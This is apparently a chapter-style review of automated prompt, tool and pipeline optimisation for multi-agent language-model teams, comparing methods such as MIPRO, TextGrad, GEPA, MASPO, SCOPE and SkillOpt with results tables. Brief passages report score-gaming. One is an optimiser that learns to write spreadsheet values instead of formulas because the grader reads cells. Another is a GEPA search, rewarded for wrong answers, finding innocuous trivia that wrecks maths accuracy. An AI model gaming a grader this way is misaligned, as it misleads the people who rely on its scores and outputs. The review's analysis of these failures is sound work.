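Their own method, MIPRO, is part of DSPy, a framework in which developers write a pipeline as a program and leave the prompts to an optimiser. It has three steps:

1. It collects worked examples by running the team on training tasks. When the final answer scores well enough, it saves each agent's input and output as a possible example for that agent.
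2. A model proposes several instructions for each agent, after reading summaries of the data and the program, some of the worked examples, and earlier prompts with their scores.
3. A statistical search picks one instruction and one set of examples per agent, scores the combination on a small batch of tasks, and uses the result to choose the next combination. From time to time it scores the most promising combinations on all the training tasks.

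With ten instructions and ten sets of examples for each of three agents, there are 100³, or a million, combinations. The search narrows these down by learning which choices tend to appear in high-scoring combinations. With the small model Llama 3 8B, MIPRO did better than the other optimisers on five of seven programs, by up to 13 points. Worked examples were often essential for the largest gains, but instructions mattered more when the task had conditional rules, such as which date to use for which question.

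The first step can produce faulty worked examples, because the team's answer can be right even when one agent's output is wrong. If the extractor reported 70 shares for Chloe instead of 80, the team would still answer Ana, and the faulty list could become a worked example. The third step can only choose among the proposals it already has, so it can't use the scores to write a better instruction.

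### Rewriting from criticism: TextGrad

TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024) introduced in the same month as agent symbolic learning, treats every piece of text in a run as a variable, whether it is a prompt, a message or an answer. Criticism passes backwards through the run much as in agent symbolic learning, but a variable v gets separate comments for each later variable w that used it:

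∂L/∂v = ⋃ ∇(v, w, ∂L/∂w), over every w that uses v.

Here L is the evaluation, ∇ is a request to a model to explain how v should change, and ⋃ means that the software collects the comments side by side. A model then receives the old prompt with all the comments on it and writes a new prompt. A team with n connections needs at most n extra model calls for the comments on one run. The notation comes from calculus, but the experiments of Melcer and colleagues are a reason not to take the analogy literally.

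To improve a prompt, TextGrad runs a small batch of tasks, joins the comments from all of them and rewrites the prompt once. It then scores the new prompt on a separate validation set and keeps it only if the score has gone up. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used batches of three and twelve rounds, with GPT-4o writing the criticism for the weaker GPT-3.5:

| Task | Starting prompt | DSPy, with 8 worked examples | TextGrad, no examples |
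|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

The optimiser learned from only 36 training questions per task. On the counting task, it also used a validation set of 100 questions, and deciding which prompts to keep took about 1,200 answers. The seven-point lead over DSPy on that task was measured on a test set of just 100 questions. On GSM8K, adding DSPy's examples to TextGrad's instruction gave 82.1%, slightly more than either alone.

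The improved GSM8K prompt tells the model to restate the problem, break it into steps and check each calculation. Newer models often do this without being told, so they would probably gain less from the prompt.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report a rise from 51% to 55% on hard science questions, but that came from revising each answer several times and taking a vote, which is a kind of retry and doesn't improve the prompt. Their prompt experiments used a single model with a single prompt, so they don't show how well the comments work after passing through several agents.

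TextGrad does not check the criticism it generates. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds a check that breaks the reasoning into steps, writes variants of each and takes a majority vote. This raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% and took an average of 5.9 extra model calls.

### How GEPA works

TextGrad always continues from its current best prompt, so it gets stuck if that prompt is a dead end. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written criticism with a pool of alternatives. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) describes the procedure for any pipeline of language models. Each candidate in the pool is a complete set of prompts for the team, and the models' weights never change.

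1. Divide the training tasks into a feedback set, for learning, and a selection set, for comparing candidates. Score the starting team on every task in the selection set.
2. Choose a candidate from the pool by the rule below, and choose one of its agents in rotation.
3. Run the candidate on a small batch from the feedback set. Save the run records, the scores and any text that the scoring produced, such as an error message from a compiler.
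4. Show a model the agent's prompt, the run records and the feedback, and ask it for a better prompt.
5. Run the changed team on the same batch. If the average score hasn't improved, discard the change.
6. Otherwise, score the new candidate on the whole selection set and add it to the pool.
7. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out, and return the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

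The rule in step 2 is what sets GEPA apart. Suppose the pool holds three versions of the extractor's prompt. Version A tells it to use the purchase date, B to list both dates, and C to use the later date. The selection set has four tasks, and each score is the share of five runs that gave the right answer:

| Task | A: purchase date | B: both dates | C: later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to a profit of $600 | **1.0** | 0.4 | **1.0** |
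| The same with twenty investors | **0.8** | 0.4 | **0.8** |
| The same, with sales in the records | **0.8** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Who placed an order first? | 0.2 | **1.0** | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

GEPA first marks the best score on each task, shown in bold. It then removes any candidate that another candidate equals or beats on every task and beats on at least one. A does this to C, so GEPA removes C, even though C has a higher average than B. B stays because no other candidate does as well on the last task. Finally, GEPA picks one of the remaining candidates at random, with a chance proportional to the number of tasks on which it is best or joint best. That is three tasks for A and one for B, so A has a 75% chance and B 25%.

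A search that always picked the prompt with the best average would never edit B again. But B gives the calculator information it needs for the last task, and its poor results elsewhere may only mean that the calculator can't tell the two dates apart. A later edit that labels the dates might produce a prompt that does well on all four tasks.

If each task had only one run, the rule could also keep a poor prompt that got a single hard task right by chance. Choosing the final prompt by average score gives some protection against this, though the search may already have used part of its budget on such prompts.

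### GEPA's results

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a newer version of MIPRO, and with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights according to a numerical score. All three worked with the open model Qwen3 8B. A run here means one attempt by the system at a task, together with its scoring:

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
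|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
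| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs on each benchmark. The abstract's figure of "up to 35x fewer rollouts" comes from IFBench, where GEPA had found its best prompts after 678 runs. But nobody could know then that no better prompt would follow, and the full search took 3,593 runs. Measured by full budgets, GEPA still used only about a sixth as many runs as GRPO on average.

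GEPA used most of its runs to score candidates on the selection set. It had learned from between 79 and 737 runs by the time it reached its best result. A smaller selection set would therefore require far fewer runs, but it would make the choice between candidates noisier.

GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. A better-tuned training run might have done more, though Agrawal and colleagues found that training all the weights gave a similar result to the variant in the table, which needs less compute. On AIME, GRPO beat GEPA by six points. The results are good evidence that a few thousand runs can improve a system more when used to rewrite prompts than to train weights, but they don't show that prompts can always replace training.

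The average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights the researchers couldn't change, rose from 53.0 to 65.2 with GEPA, 59.1 with TextGrad and 58.7 with MIPROv2. The model averaged 62.0 with unchanged prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B. A developer may therefore be able to find prompts with a cheap model and use them with an expensive one.

To test GEPA's selection rule, Agrawal and colleagues reran the search on the first four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, changing only that rule. The average score started at 48.8. It rose to 54.9 when the search always continued from the best candidate, to 54.0 when it kept the four best, and to 61.3 with GEPA's rule. On IFBench, always continuing from the best candidate lowered the score from 36.9 to 30.4, even though the search had chosen its prompts by their scores on other tasks of the same kind.

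GEPA can also merge two candidates by taking some agents' prompts from one and some from the other. Merging raised the score by one point with GPT-4.1 Mini but lowered it by 2.5 points with Qwen3 8B, and Agrawal and colleagues suspect that merging came at the wrong time in the search.

The criticism can add specific guidance to a prompt. For example, one agent in the HotpotQA pipeline writes a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. Its starting prompt was one line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA added an explanation that the query should look for what the first search missed. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the agent should search for the region. The new prompt includes a sample query about the population of Madeira in 2011, which presumably comes from a training question. It is still much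 shorter than a prompt full of worked examples. MIPROv2's prompts were up to 9.2 times as long as GEPA's, and a team has to process the full prompt on every run.

The search will raise whatever score it is given. When Agrawal and colleagues rewarded wrong answers, GEPA found harmless-looking trivia about honey and dolphins that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%. The model mostly copied the placeholder from the answer format instead of filling it in. A sentence that looks irrelevant can evidently make a prompt fail, which is another reason to test every edit.

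### When a better prompt hurts the next agent

Suppose the optimiser tells the extractor to be thorough, and the extractor starts to report both dates, the broker's fees and a note on each investor. Someone who judged its output alone might well prefer the new version. But the calculator now has two dates to choose from and picks the wrong one more often. *MASPO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term local-global misalignment for cases like this, where an agent does its own job better but makes the team's result worse.

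Their method, MASPO, scores a new prompt for one agent by comparing the old and new outputs at three places. A judging model decides which output is better, so the method doesn't need correct answers. The score is an average over a batch of ten tasks:

R = mean of (0.4 a + 0.4 b + 0.2 c).

For each task, a is 1 if the agent's own output improved and 0 otherwise, b is the share of the next agents whose outputs improved, and c is 1 if the team's final answer improved and 0 otherwise. Suppose the thorough prompt improves the extractor's output on eight tasks, but the calculator's output and the final answer on only three. It scores 0.32 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.50. A plainer prompt that improves the extractor's output on five tasks and the other two on seven scores higher, at 0.20 + 0.28 + 0.14 = 0.62. One flaw is that the formula treats harm to later outputs the same as no change, since b and c are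 zero in both cases.

MASPO stores the cases in which the agent improved but the next agent or the final answer didn't, and shows up to three of them to the optimiser when it writes the next prompts. It makes three passes through the team, editing the agents in order and giving each only three rounds of edits per pass. This keeps the extractor from adapting too closely to a calculator that is about to change. When MASPO returns to an agent, it discards the old scores and compares the saved prompts again, because the inputs they were tested on have changed.

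Wang and colleagues tested this on six benchmarks in maths, science and code. Qwen3 8B did the tasks, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and judged the prompts:

| System | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent, direct answer | 65.3% |
| One agent, prompt improved by MASPO's search | 68.9% |
| Sequential team, original prompts | 65.3% |
| Sequential team, each prompt judged only by its own agent's output | 67.8% |
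| Sequential team, full MASPO | 70.4% |

Judging prompts by their effect on the rest of the team added 2.6 points. SPO, an existing optimiser that also doesn't need to be given the correct answers, reached 67.9% with the same number of calls to Gemini, so MASPO's lead doesn't come from making more calls.

The evidence that the team itself helps is weaker. With the original prompts, the team did no better than one agent answering directly. After optimisation, it scored 1.5 points higher than the optimised single agent, but more than three quarters of that lead came from one set of 198 science questions. The team also makes more model calls per question. Storing misalignment cases appeared to help only because of the same science questions. On the other five benchmarks, the version without stored cases did slightly better.

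The improved prompts also worked with other models, raising the team's average from 71.8% to 75.9% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 84.9% to 87.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. MASPO also worked from poor starting prompts. When every agent started with only "Answer the question:", the team reached 70.0%.

### Finding the weak agents in a software team

MASPO scores an edit by its downstream effects. Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing LLM-Based Multi-Agent System with Textual Feedback*, instead try to direct criticism to the right agents. They worked with a role-based software team much like ChatDev's. A model called the locator reads the feedback on the finished program, the role descriptions and the agents' messages, then identifies the agents that did badly and explains why. A second request then produces revised prompts for those agents.

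The whole procedure learned from five software tasks, with GPT-4 in every role. These are some of the results on 100 other tasks:

| Measure | Original prompts | Criticism without a locator | With the locator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality (0 to 10) | 6.90 | 6.74 | 7.26 |
| Robustness (0 to 10) | 6.75 | 7.11 | 7.74 |
| Test coverage (0 to 10) | 0.32 | 6.31 | 7.81 |
| Lines of documentation | 3.80 | 16.07 | 20.33 |
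| Style violations (fewer is better) | 6.62 | 6.90 | 3.24 |

The middle column is an imitation of TextGrad that rewrites all the prompts directly from the feedback. It made functionality slightly worse, while the version with the locator improved every measure. The large gain in test coverage is less impressive than it looks, because the original score of 0.32 suggests that the team hardly ever wrote tests, and a developer could probably have fixed most of that by asking for them. The documentation measure counts lines, so it rewards comments whether or not they help anyone. Functionality matters most, and the version with the locator improved it by about a third of a point, as scored by the same model that wrote the feedback.

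Shen and colleagues also compared rewriting all the weak agents at each step with rewriting one of them, chosen at random. Rewriting all of them usually did better. But both versions had five steps, so rewriting one at a time made far fewer edits, and the comparison doesn't show which is better for the same number of edits. They also found that they could collect all the feedback in advance, from runs with the original prompts, and lose little, with functionality still reaching 7.22. This finding is more useful for a small budget, and it means people could write the feedback on those few runs themselves.

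Some of the rewritten prompts contained details of a particular training task, even though the optimiser was instructed to give general advice. This is hardly surprising with five training tasks, and it is worth reading the final prompts and deleting such details.

### Prompts before pipeline

If the pipeline is open to change as well, a developer has to decide what to improve first. Prompts that suit a debate may not suit a vote, and a pipeline may look bad only because its prompts are. Multi-Agent System Search, from Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Design*, starts with the prompts, then chooses a pipeline, then returns to the prompts:

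1. It improves the prompt of a single agent. With that agent as a starting point, it improves the prompts of several small building blocks, such as two agents and a third that compares their answers.
2. It builds ten pipelines from these blocks, favouring blocks that helped most compared with the single agent, and picks the pipeline with the best validation score.
3. It improves all the prompts in that pipeline together.

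MIPRO does the prompt work in the first and third stages. The following are averages of the scores on eight tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024:

| After this stage | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, original prompt | 63.5 | – |
| Single agent, improved prompt | 68.0 | 4.5 |
| Best building block, improved prompts | 74.2 | 6.2 |
| Best pipeline | 77.3 | 3.2 |
| Prompts improved together | 78.8 | 1.5 |

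Most of the gain came before the pipeline search began. The rise from 68.0 to 74.2 also reflects extra computation, though, because a building block uses several agents instead of one. The last stage added 4.7 points on HotpotQA and 3.8 on a reading test with arithmetic, but little on most of the others, and the score on one set of questions fell by 1.2 points. Fitting prompts to one another may not help much when they already work well separately.

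On HotpotQA, Zhou and colleagues got worse results when they skipped the first stage and searched for a pipeline with the original prompts. With the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash, a complete search cost $5.09. The resulting team got 81.0% on competition maths, compared with 71.7% for an ordinary debate at a similar cost per question. The same search reached only 73.3% with an older prompt optimiser that tries out instructions but no worked examples.

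One of the best prompts in this study contains odd leftovers from the request that produced it: a summary of the dataset, an urgent story about a live news broadcast, and a tip on writing clear instructions that was meant for the optimiser. Zhou and colleagues kept the prompt because it scored better. A search that selects by score will keep such text as long as the prompt scores well. But if the prompt later fails on a new model, a developer will have trouble working out which part to repair.

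### Against expert prompts in a research team

Few of these experiments start from prompts that a professional would use. The study of a deep research team by Câmara and colleagues, from April 2026, is an exception. One agent plans the searches, several readers extract evidence from documents, another agent merges their notes, and a writer produces the report. Câmara and colleagues had 109 computer science questions, each with a list of what a good answer should contain. They used 29 for training, 30 for choosing between versions and 50 for the final test. Every optimiser had a limit of $50 per round, and GPT-4.1 Mini played all the parts, including the judge:

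| Optimiser | From one-line prompts (0.513) | From expert prompts (0.667) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general prompt optimiser | 0.583 | 0.667 |
| TextGrad | 0.654 | 0.672 |
| GEPA | 0.685 | 0.670 |
| GEPA with instructions written for this task | 0.705 | 0.701 |

OpenAI's tool had no access to the run records or the scores, which probably explains why it helped so little. TextGrad and GEPA improved one-line prompts to about the level of the expert ones, but TextGrad and standard GEPA could hardly improve on the expert prompts. Only GEPA with special instructions beat the expert prompts by a larger margin, and someone had to write those instructions, so the best result also relied on some human expertise.

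The scoring may have made the task easier for an optimiser. Citations and quoted excerpts made up 30% of the score, and adding a sentence to the writer's prompt can increase both without improving the research. Learning from the team's run records also required a model that could read very long inputs. Câmara and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Qwen3 models, but had to shorten the records so much to make them fit that the first results were worse.

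### Choosing a method

These studies used different models, teams and benchmarks, so their scores don't give a single ranking. They do give a fair idea of where each method is worth trying first:

| Situation | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, cheap runs, only a numerical score | OPRO | Thousands of answers and a strong optimiser |
| Several agents, cheap runs, known final answers | MIPRO | Room in the prompts for worked examples |
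| One prompt and a strong model to criticise it | TextGrad | A few dozen training tasks and a validation set |
| Several agents, costly runs, scoring that explains itself | GEPA | Hundreds to thousands of runs, mostly for selection |
| No known answers | MASPO | About 50 sample tasks and a reliable judge |
| Quality criteria instead of right answers | Locating and rewriting weak agents | A handful of tasks with written feedback |
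| Pipeline not yet fixed | Multi-Agent System Search | 50 to 100 validation tasks with known answers |

It takes more tasks to test a prompt edit than to come up with one. Three failed runs can be enough to suggest a good sentence to add, but checking whether it helps takes more runs than that. A developer with 60 solved tasks should probably use most of them to choose between edits and run the final test.

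If each run costs $0.10, a GEPA search of the average length in the Qwen experiments would cost about $390 for the investor team, enough to retry about 3,900 tasks once. Stopping after 700 runs would cut the cost to $70 but lower the chance of finding the best prompt.

A scoring program can return an explanation along with the score. In the investor task, a program that has the correct purchases could return only 0, or it could return 0 with a note that the price reported for Ben is from 2 March, although his purchase went through on 9 March. The note takes almost no extra work to produce. MIPRO would not use it, but GEPA could use it in the next edit.

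## Changing tools and carrying lessons to the next task

Prompt optimisers such as GEPA usually finish before a team starts work, and any lessons from that work are lost unless the system stores them. MetaGPT's simulated software company had this problem because it ran each project independently. In an appendix, Hong and colleagues describe a first attempt to fix it. After a project, each agent saves a summary of the feedback it received in long-term memory. Before the next project, it reviews that feedback and rewrites its constraint prompt, the part of its role description that sets the rules for its work.

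Only these constraints change, while the formats of the documents that agents exchange stay the same, which Hong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If the investor team worked like this, the extractor could learn to look for the purchase date. But if its output form had a single field called "date", the calculator still couldn't tell which date it had received. The procedure also has no step that tests whether a new constraint helps, and Hong and colleagues give no measured result for the procedure. MetaGPT's published scores come from the version that doesn't learn between projects.

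### Revising, deleting and writing tools

A team can also store a lesson as code. The investor team's extractor uses a function to open the broker's records, and an optimiser could add the rule about purchase dates to that function's description. It could also replace the function with one that returns the purchase price for a named investor, so that the extractor can't call the old one by mistake. A description only helps if the model follows it, but a function does the same thing every time, so if the new one mistakenly looked up the order date, it would get every delayed purchase wrong.

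Agent symbolic learning makes the same choice between editing, deleting and creating tools, but its main benchmarks ran with tools switched off. Better evidence comes from AgentOptimizer, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Training of Language Model Agents with Functions as Learnable Weights*, tested on tools alone. It treats an agent's functions much as ordinary training treats weights:

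1. The agent attempts 10 or 20 training tasks. At first, its only tool is a Python interpreter.
2. GPT-4 reads the run records, the results and the code of the current functions. It can add, revise or remove a function, and it makes up to three such changes per round. For a new function, it writes a name, a description, the arguments and the code.
3. The agent attempts the same tasks again. If its success rate drops, the software restores the old functions and shows GPT-4 the failed version and its score in the next round.
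4. The process stops after a set number of rounds, or earlier if the score stops improving.

After learning from ten questions, a GPT-4 agent improved from 16% to 23% on 100 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical research tasks. Accuracy on new competition maths problems rose in 11 of 14 combinations of subject and agent. Some of the learning didn't carry over, though. A GPT-3.5 agent that answered questions about tables went from 30% to 67% on its training questions, but only from 51% to 56% on new ones.

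Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method and tested the GPT-4 agent on three maths subjects. These are the averages:

| Version | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| No added functions | 52.9% |
| GPT-4 writes the whole set of functions again each round | 52.9% |
| Gradual changes, but no restoring of old functions and no early stop | 57.5% |
| Full method | 60.9% |

Rewriting all the functions each round did not improve performance on average, probably because it discarded the useful ones. Zhang and colleagues chose three subjects on which the full method had done especially well, so its lead may be smaller on others.

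Zhang and colleagues had less success with a larger training set. When they drew a new batch of problems each round from a pool of 100, the results mostly didn't improve, and batches of 20 gave results 7.8% worse than a fixed set of 20. They suspect that the changing examples made the functions unstable. The test for restoring old functions may also have become unreliable, because a good function can seem to lower the score if the next batch is harder.

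Most of the learned functions were simple, such as one that extracts the text from a PDF. Their descriptions still needed checking. One function is described as calculating differences for a list of numbers, but its code only subtracts the second number from the first.

Newer models write programs like these as they work. *CUAWright* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saved at least one program in 84.8% of the tasks in OSWorld 2, a benchmark of computer use. In one task, the agent had to find medical records among the files on a desktop, and it wrote a program that combined all the images into one so it could read them together. The agent used about a quarter of its 776 files more than once, but this doesn't show whether any of them helped with a later task.

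A team that keeps its tools has to stop the collection from filling up with near-duplicates. In the *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026) system, a manager agent asks a developer agent for new tools, and after each batch of tasks the software merges similar ones, such as several programs for reading web pages. The method in *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) writes a tool only when it can't find a suitable one in its library. It runs the new tool to check it, splits it into small functions and leaves out any that closely resemble existing ones. When the library is full, it deletes functions that agents seldom use. That could be a mistake for the investor team, which might need a function for share splits only once a year.

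Generated tools also need testing. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that even leading models struggled to write precise interfaces and working code in one attempt. A function that works by itself can still make the library harder to use, so the benchmark in *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) returns to an earlier kind of task after the library has changed. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) describes a good way to measure lasting improvement. One agent answers training questions about a large collection of files, while two others propose tools and repairs without seeing the correct answers. The researchers then freeze the library and test it on different questions about the same files.

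### From run records to guidelines

Some lessons are easier to write as advice than as code, such as trying a synonym when a search finds little. ExpeL (2023) has an agent attempt training tasks, then compares its failed and successful attempts to build a list of insights. A model can add insights to the list, edit them, or vote them up or down. *ReasoningBank* (2025) also derives general strategies from successes and failures, and makes several attempts at a task to get more examples to compare.

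Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps a "playbook" of short strategies under fixed headings. After each task, it reviews what happened in one step and updates the playbook in another. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) objects that an agent which makes a mistake at the start of a long task learns nothing from it until the task is over, and that agents with different jobs are given the same playbook.

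Their own method, SCOPE, changes each agent's prompt during the task. They had noticed about 70 cases in which an agent called a tool by the wrong name and didn't correct itself, even though the error message listed the right names. SCOPE turns such events into guidelines as follows:

1. After an error or a completed step, a model reads the run record and proposes two guidelines of one to three lines each. After an error, they should prevent it from happening again. After a success, they should make the work faster or more thorough.
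2. A second request picks the better guideline. A third decides whether it applies only to this task or more generally, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. General guidelines with a confidence of at least 0.85 stay in the agent's prompt for later tasks. The others disappear when the task ends.
4. Each lasting guideline belongs to one of seven topics. When a topic has more than ten, a model resolves contradictions, deletes guidelines that a more general one covers, and merges similar ones.

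The prompt of agent n is therefore

P_n = B_n + L_n + C_n,

where B_n is its original prompt, L_n its lasting guidelines and C_n the guidelines for the current task. For the investor team's extractor, L_n could contain the rule about purchase dates and C_n the fact that Ben's purchase went through on 9 March. But SCOPE doesn't receive the correct answers, and misreading a date produces no error message. It would learn the rule only if the model reading the run record noticed the mistake.

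Pei and colleagues tested SCOPE on a team with a planner and three specialists for searching, analysis and web browsing. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and they used 165 questions from GAIA:

| System | HLE | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Original team | 14.2% | 32.7% |
| With ACE, adapted to this team | 23.7% | 38.2% |
| With SCOPE | 38.6% | 57.0% |

These scores count a question as solved if either of two runs got it right. The original team ran twice with the same prompts, while SCOPE ran once with guidelines that favoured speed and once with guidelines that favoured thoroughness. In practice, a team would have to choose between the two answers without knowing which was right, so SCOPE's scores for each run alone, 44.9% and 46.1% on GAIA, are a better estimate of what a user would get. Both are still much higher than the 32.7% the original team reached with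 two attempts.

More computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. On 100 HLE questions, having a model reflect after every step more than doubled the number of model calls but raised the score only from 15% to 16%. SCOPE reached 36% with 4% more calls, though the agents read about two and a half times as many tokens. SCOPE also raised the GAIA score of a newer model, GPT-5.4, from 49.8% to 67.3%.

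The results show less clearly how much the team carries over from one task to the next. SCOPE can also rescue a task already under way, much as a retry can, and the scores include this benefit. Separating lasting guidelines from temporary ones added 3.6 points on GAIA, or six questions. The confidence threshold of 0.85 scored best of five values on the same questions, about ten points above 0.5 and 0.95. If Pei and colleagues chose it for that reason, the reported score is somewhat too high.

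### Keeping only edits that raise the score

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) improves a "skill", a document of instructions that an agent reads before each task, without changing the agent's model. It keeps a change to the skill only if the change raises the score on development tasks, whereas SCOPE keeps a guideline when a model is confident in it.

In each round, the agent attempts about 40 training tasks with the current document. A second model, the optimiser, reads the failures and successes in separate groups of eight and proposes passages to add, delete or replace. It then merges and ranks the proposals and applies only the best few, at most four in early rounds and two in later ones. This limit makes it less likely that a rewrite will delete rules that already work. Finally, the agent attempts the development tasks with the new document s_new, which replaces the current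 one, s, only if

average score(s_new) > average score(s).

An edit that only ties the current score fails the test. The optimiser receives each rejected edit, along with any drop in score, when it proposes the next ones. After each pass through the training tasks, it also compares the results on 20 of them using the older and newer documents. It writes longer-term advice in a protected part of the document, and this advice has to pass the same test.

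With GPT-5.5, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a document to 82.3% with the final documents. Each final document was at most about 2,000 tokens long and came from one to four accepted updates. Producing each one took between 21 and 214 million tokens, but using it adds only the tokens needed to read it.

One rule the agent learned is to write calculated values into a spreadsheet instead of formulas. This raises the score because the benchmark's grading program reads the values in the cells. An accountant who wants a spreadsheet that updates itself would prefer formulas.

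SkillOpt's gains are also smaller when measured against the document it started from. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about office documents, Yang and colleagues report a rise from 33.1% without a document to 72.1% after a single accepted update, but the optimiser had started from a short document. Xue and Yang (2026) repeated the experiment in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*. Their starting document already scored 58.7%, and SkillOpt raised this to 70.3%.

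Xue and Yang tested SkillOpt on eight combinations of a benchmark and a model, and it improved on the starting document in seven. On spreadsheets with a small Qwen model, the score fell slightly, from 21.1% to 19.6%. When the same small model also served as the optimiser on a question-answering benchmark, the score fell slightly, from 66.9% to 65.8%.

Yang and colleagues also tested SkillOpt with some of its parts removed. On spreadsheets, the score fell from 77.5% to 75.7% without the limit on edits and to 72.9% without the record of rejected edits. It fell to 55.0% when they removed both the comparison after each pass and the optimiser's notes on which edits had worked. All these versions kept the development test, so the results don't show how much it contributes. The experiments with Game24 and political statements are better evidence of its value, since removing a similar test there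 hurt performance the most.

### How stored lessons go wrong

Every lesson in a prompt takes up space on every later task, whether or not it is relevant. *SkillMOO* (2026) examines a log of edits to software agents' skills. Of the 16 edits that removed skills, 13 raised the share of tests passed, while none of the nine that added skills did. The edits weren't a controlled comparison, but they fit with Hu's experiment, in which a much longer playbook coincided with worse results. SCOPE's merging of guidelines is weaker evidence, because it raised the GAIA score by only 1.8 points, or three questions.

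A lesson can also come from results that were right by luck. Ana's and Chloe's purchases went through on the day they ordered, so an extractor that always used the order date would get both right. After a week of similar records, "use the order date" might look like a proven rule. SCOPE has a similar risk because 61% of its guidelines on GAIA came from steps that ran without an error, and such steps can still be wrong.

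Learning from more cases helps. SkillOpt's spreadsheet score was 47.5% when it learned from one training example and 78.0% when it learned from all of them, although both versions had to pass a development test. *Branch2Skill* (2026) combines evidence from several reasoning trees before each edit to distinguish a recurring weakness from a single mistake. Its test requires only that none of the chosen scores fall, so a lesson that has no effect can pass.

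*FilingLoop* (2026), a system for reviewing company filings, rejects lessons that contain company names or copy long passages from the reference comments. Similar checks for the investor team could reject the lesson "Ben bought on 9 March" but not "always use the later date". Only a test on other records would show that the second lesson is wrong. A harmful lesson can still pass a test if it raises the score, as *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes for SkillOpt.

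Advice that suits one agent can also be wrong for another. "Work only from the figures you receive" is good advice for the calculator, but it would stop the extractor from opening the broker's records. SCOPE avoids this by giving each agent its own guidelines. On GAIA, the browsing agent collected 39 guidelines and the search agent 14. Pei and colleagues argue that shared guidelines would conflict, for example if the browsing agent had to follow a rule about taking fewer steps. They show that the guidelines differ between agents but don't compare the team's scores with shared and separate guidelines.

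There is better evidence that the same advice can affect models differently. In the SkillOpt experiments, an expert-written guide to simulated household tasks raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.6% to 91.8% but lowered GPT-5.4-mini's from 73.1% to 56.7%. A guide to spreadsheet tasks that SkillOpt had written for GPT-5.4 raised the smaller GPT-5.4-nano's score by only 3 points, while one written for GPT-5.4-nano raised it by 19. If a team's agents run on different models, a developer should test a shared lesson on each model.

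## Searching for a better pipeline

Having another agent reread the broker's records after the extractor has finished requires a change to the pipeline, such as adding a checking agent before the calculator. A lesson in the extractor's prompt can't do this. A developer can add the checking agent by hand and see whether the score goes up. Pipeline search automates this process with a program that generates many arrangements of agents, tests each on development tasks and keeps the best.

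### Pipelines as graphs and as code

A pipeline can be described as a graph, with agents as nodes and messages as connections. If the agents always act in the same order, n agents have n(n − 1)/2 possible connections from an earlier agent to a later one, and each can be present or absent. Three agents therefore allow 2³ = 8 arrangements, while ten allow 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion.

GPTSwarm, which Zhuge and colleagues published in 2024, searches such graphs by giving every possible connection a probability. It samples a batch of graphs, runs them, and makes the connections in successful graphs more likely. If u(G) is the score of graph G and p(G) the probability of sampling it, the direction of each update is

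∇J ≈ (1/M) Σ u(G_m) ∇ log p(G_m),

averaged over M sampled graphs. When *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the method, every connection started with a probability of 10%, and each round sampled 20 graphs. GPTSwarm also improves the prompts at the nodes.

In practice, the graph search mostly saves money. Zhou and colleagues, who developed Multi-Agent System Search, found that it was better at pruning a fully connected team than at raising its score. The search also produces one fixed graph that is used for every task. *Adaptive Orchestration of Modular Generative Information Access Systems* (2025) criticises this because users and questions differ.

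A plain graph also has trouble with conditions and loops. Suppose the extractor should run again only if a checker finds a problem. In code this is easy to write:

```
plan = planner(task)
purchases = extractor(plan, records)
for attempt in range(2):
    problems = checker(purchases, records)
    if not problems:
        break
    purchases = extractor(plan, records, problems)
return calculator(purchases, prices)
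```

Code can express any pipeline that a computer can run, and language models have been trained extensively to write it. But there are infinitely many possible programs, and most are useless.

### An archive of designs

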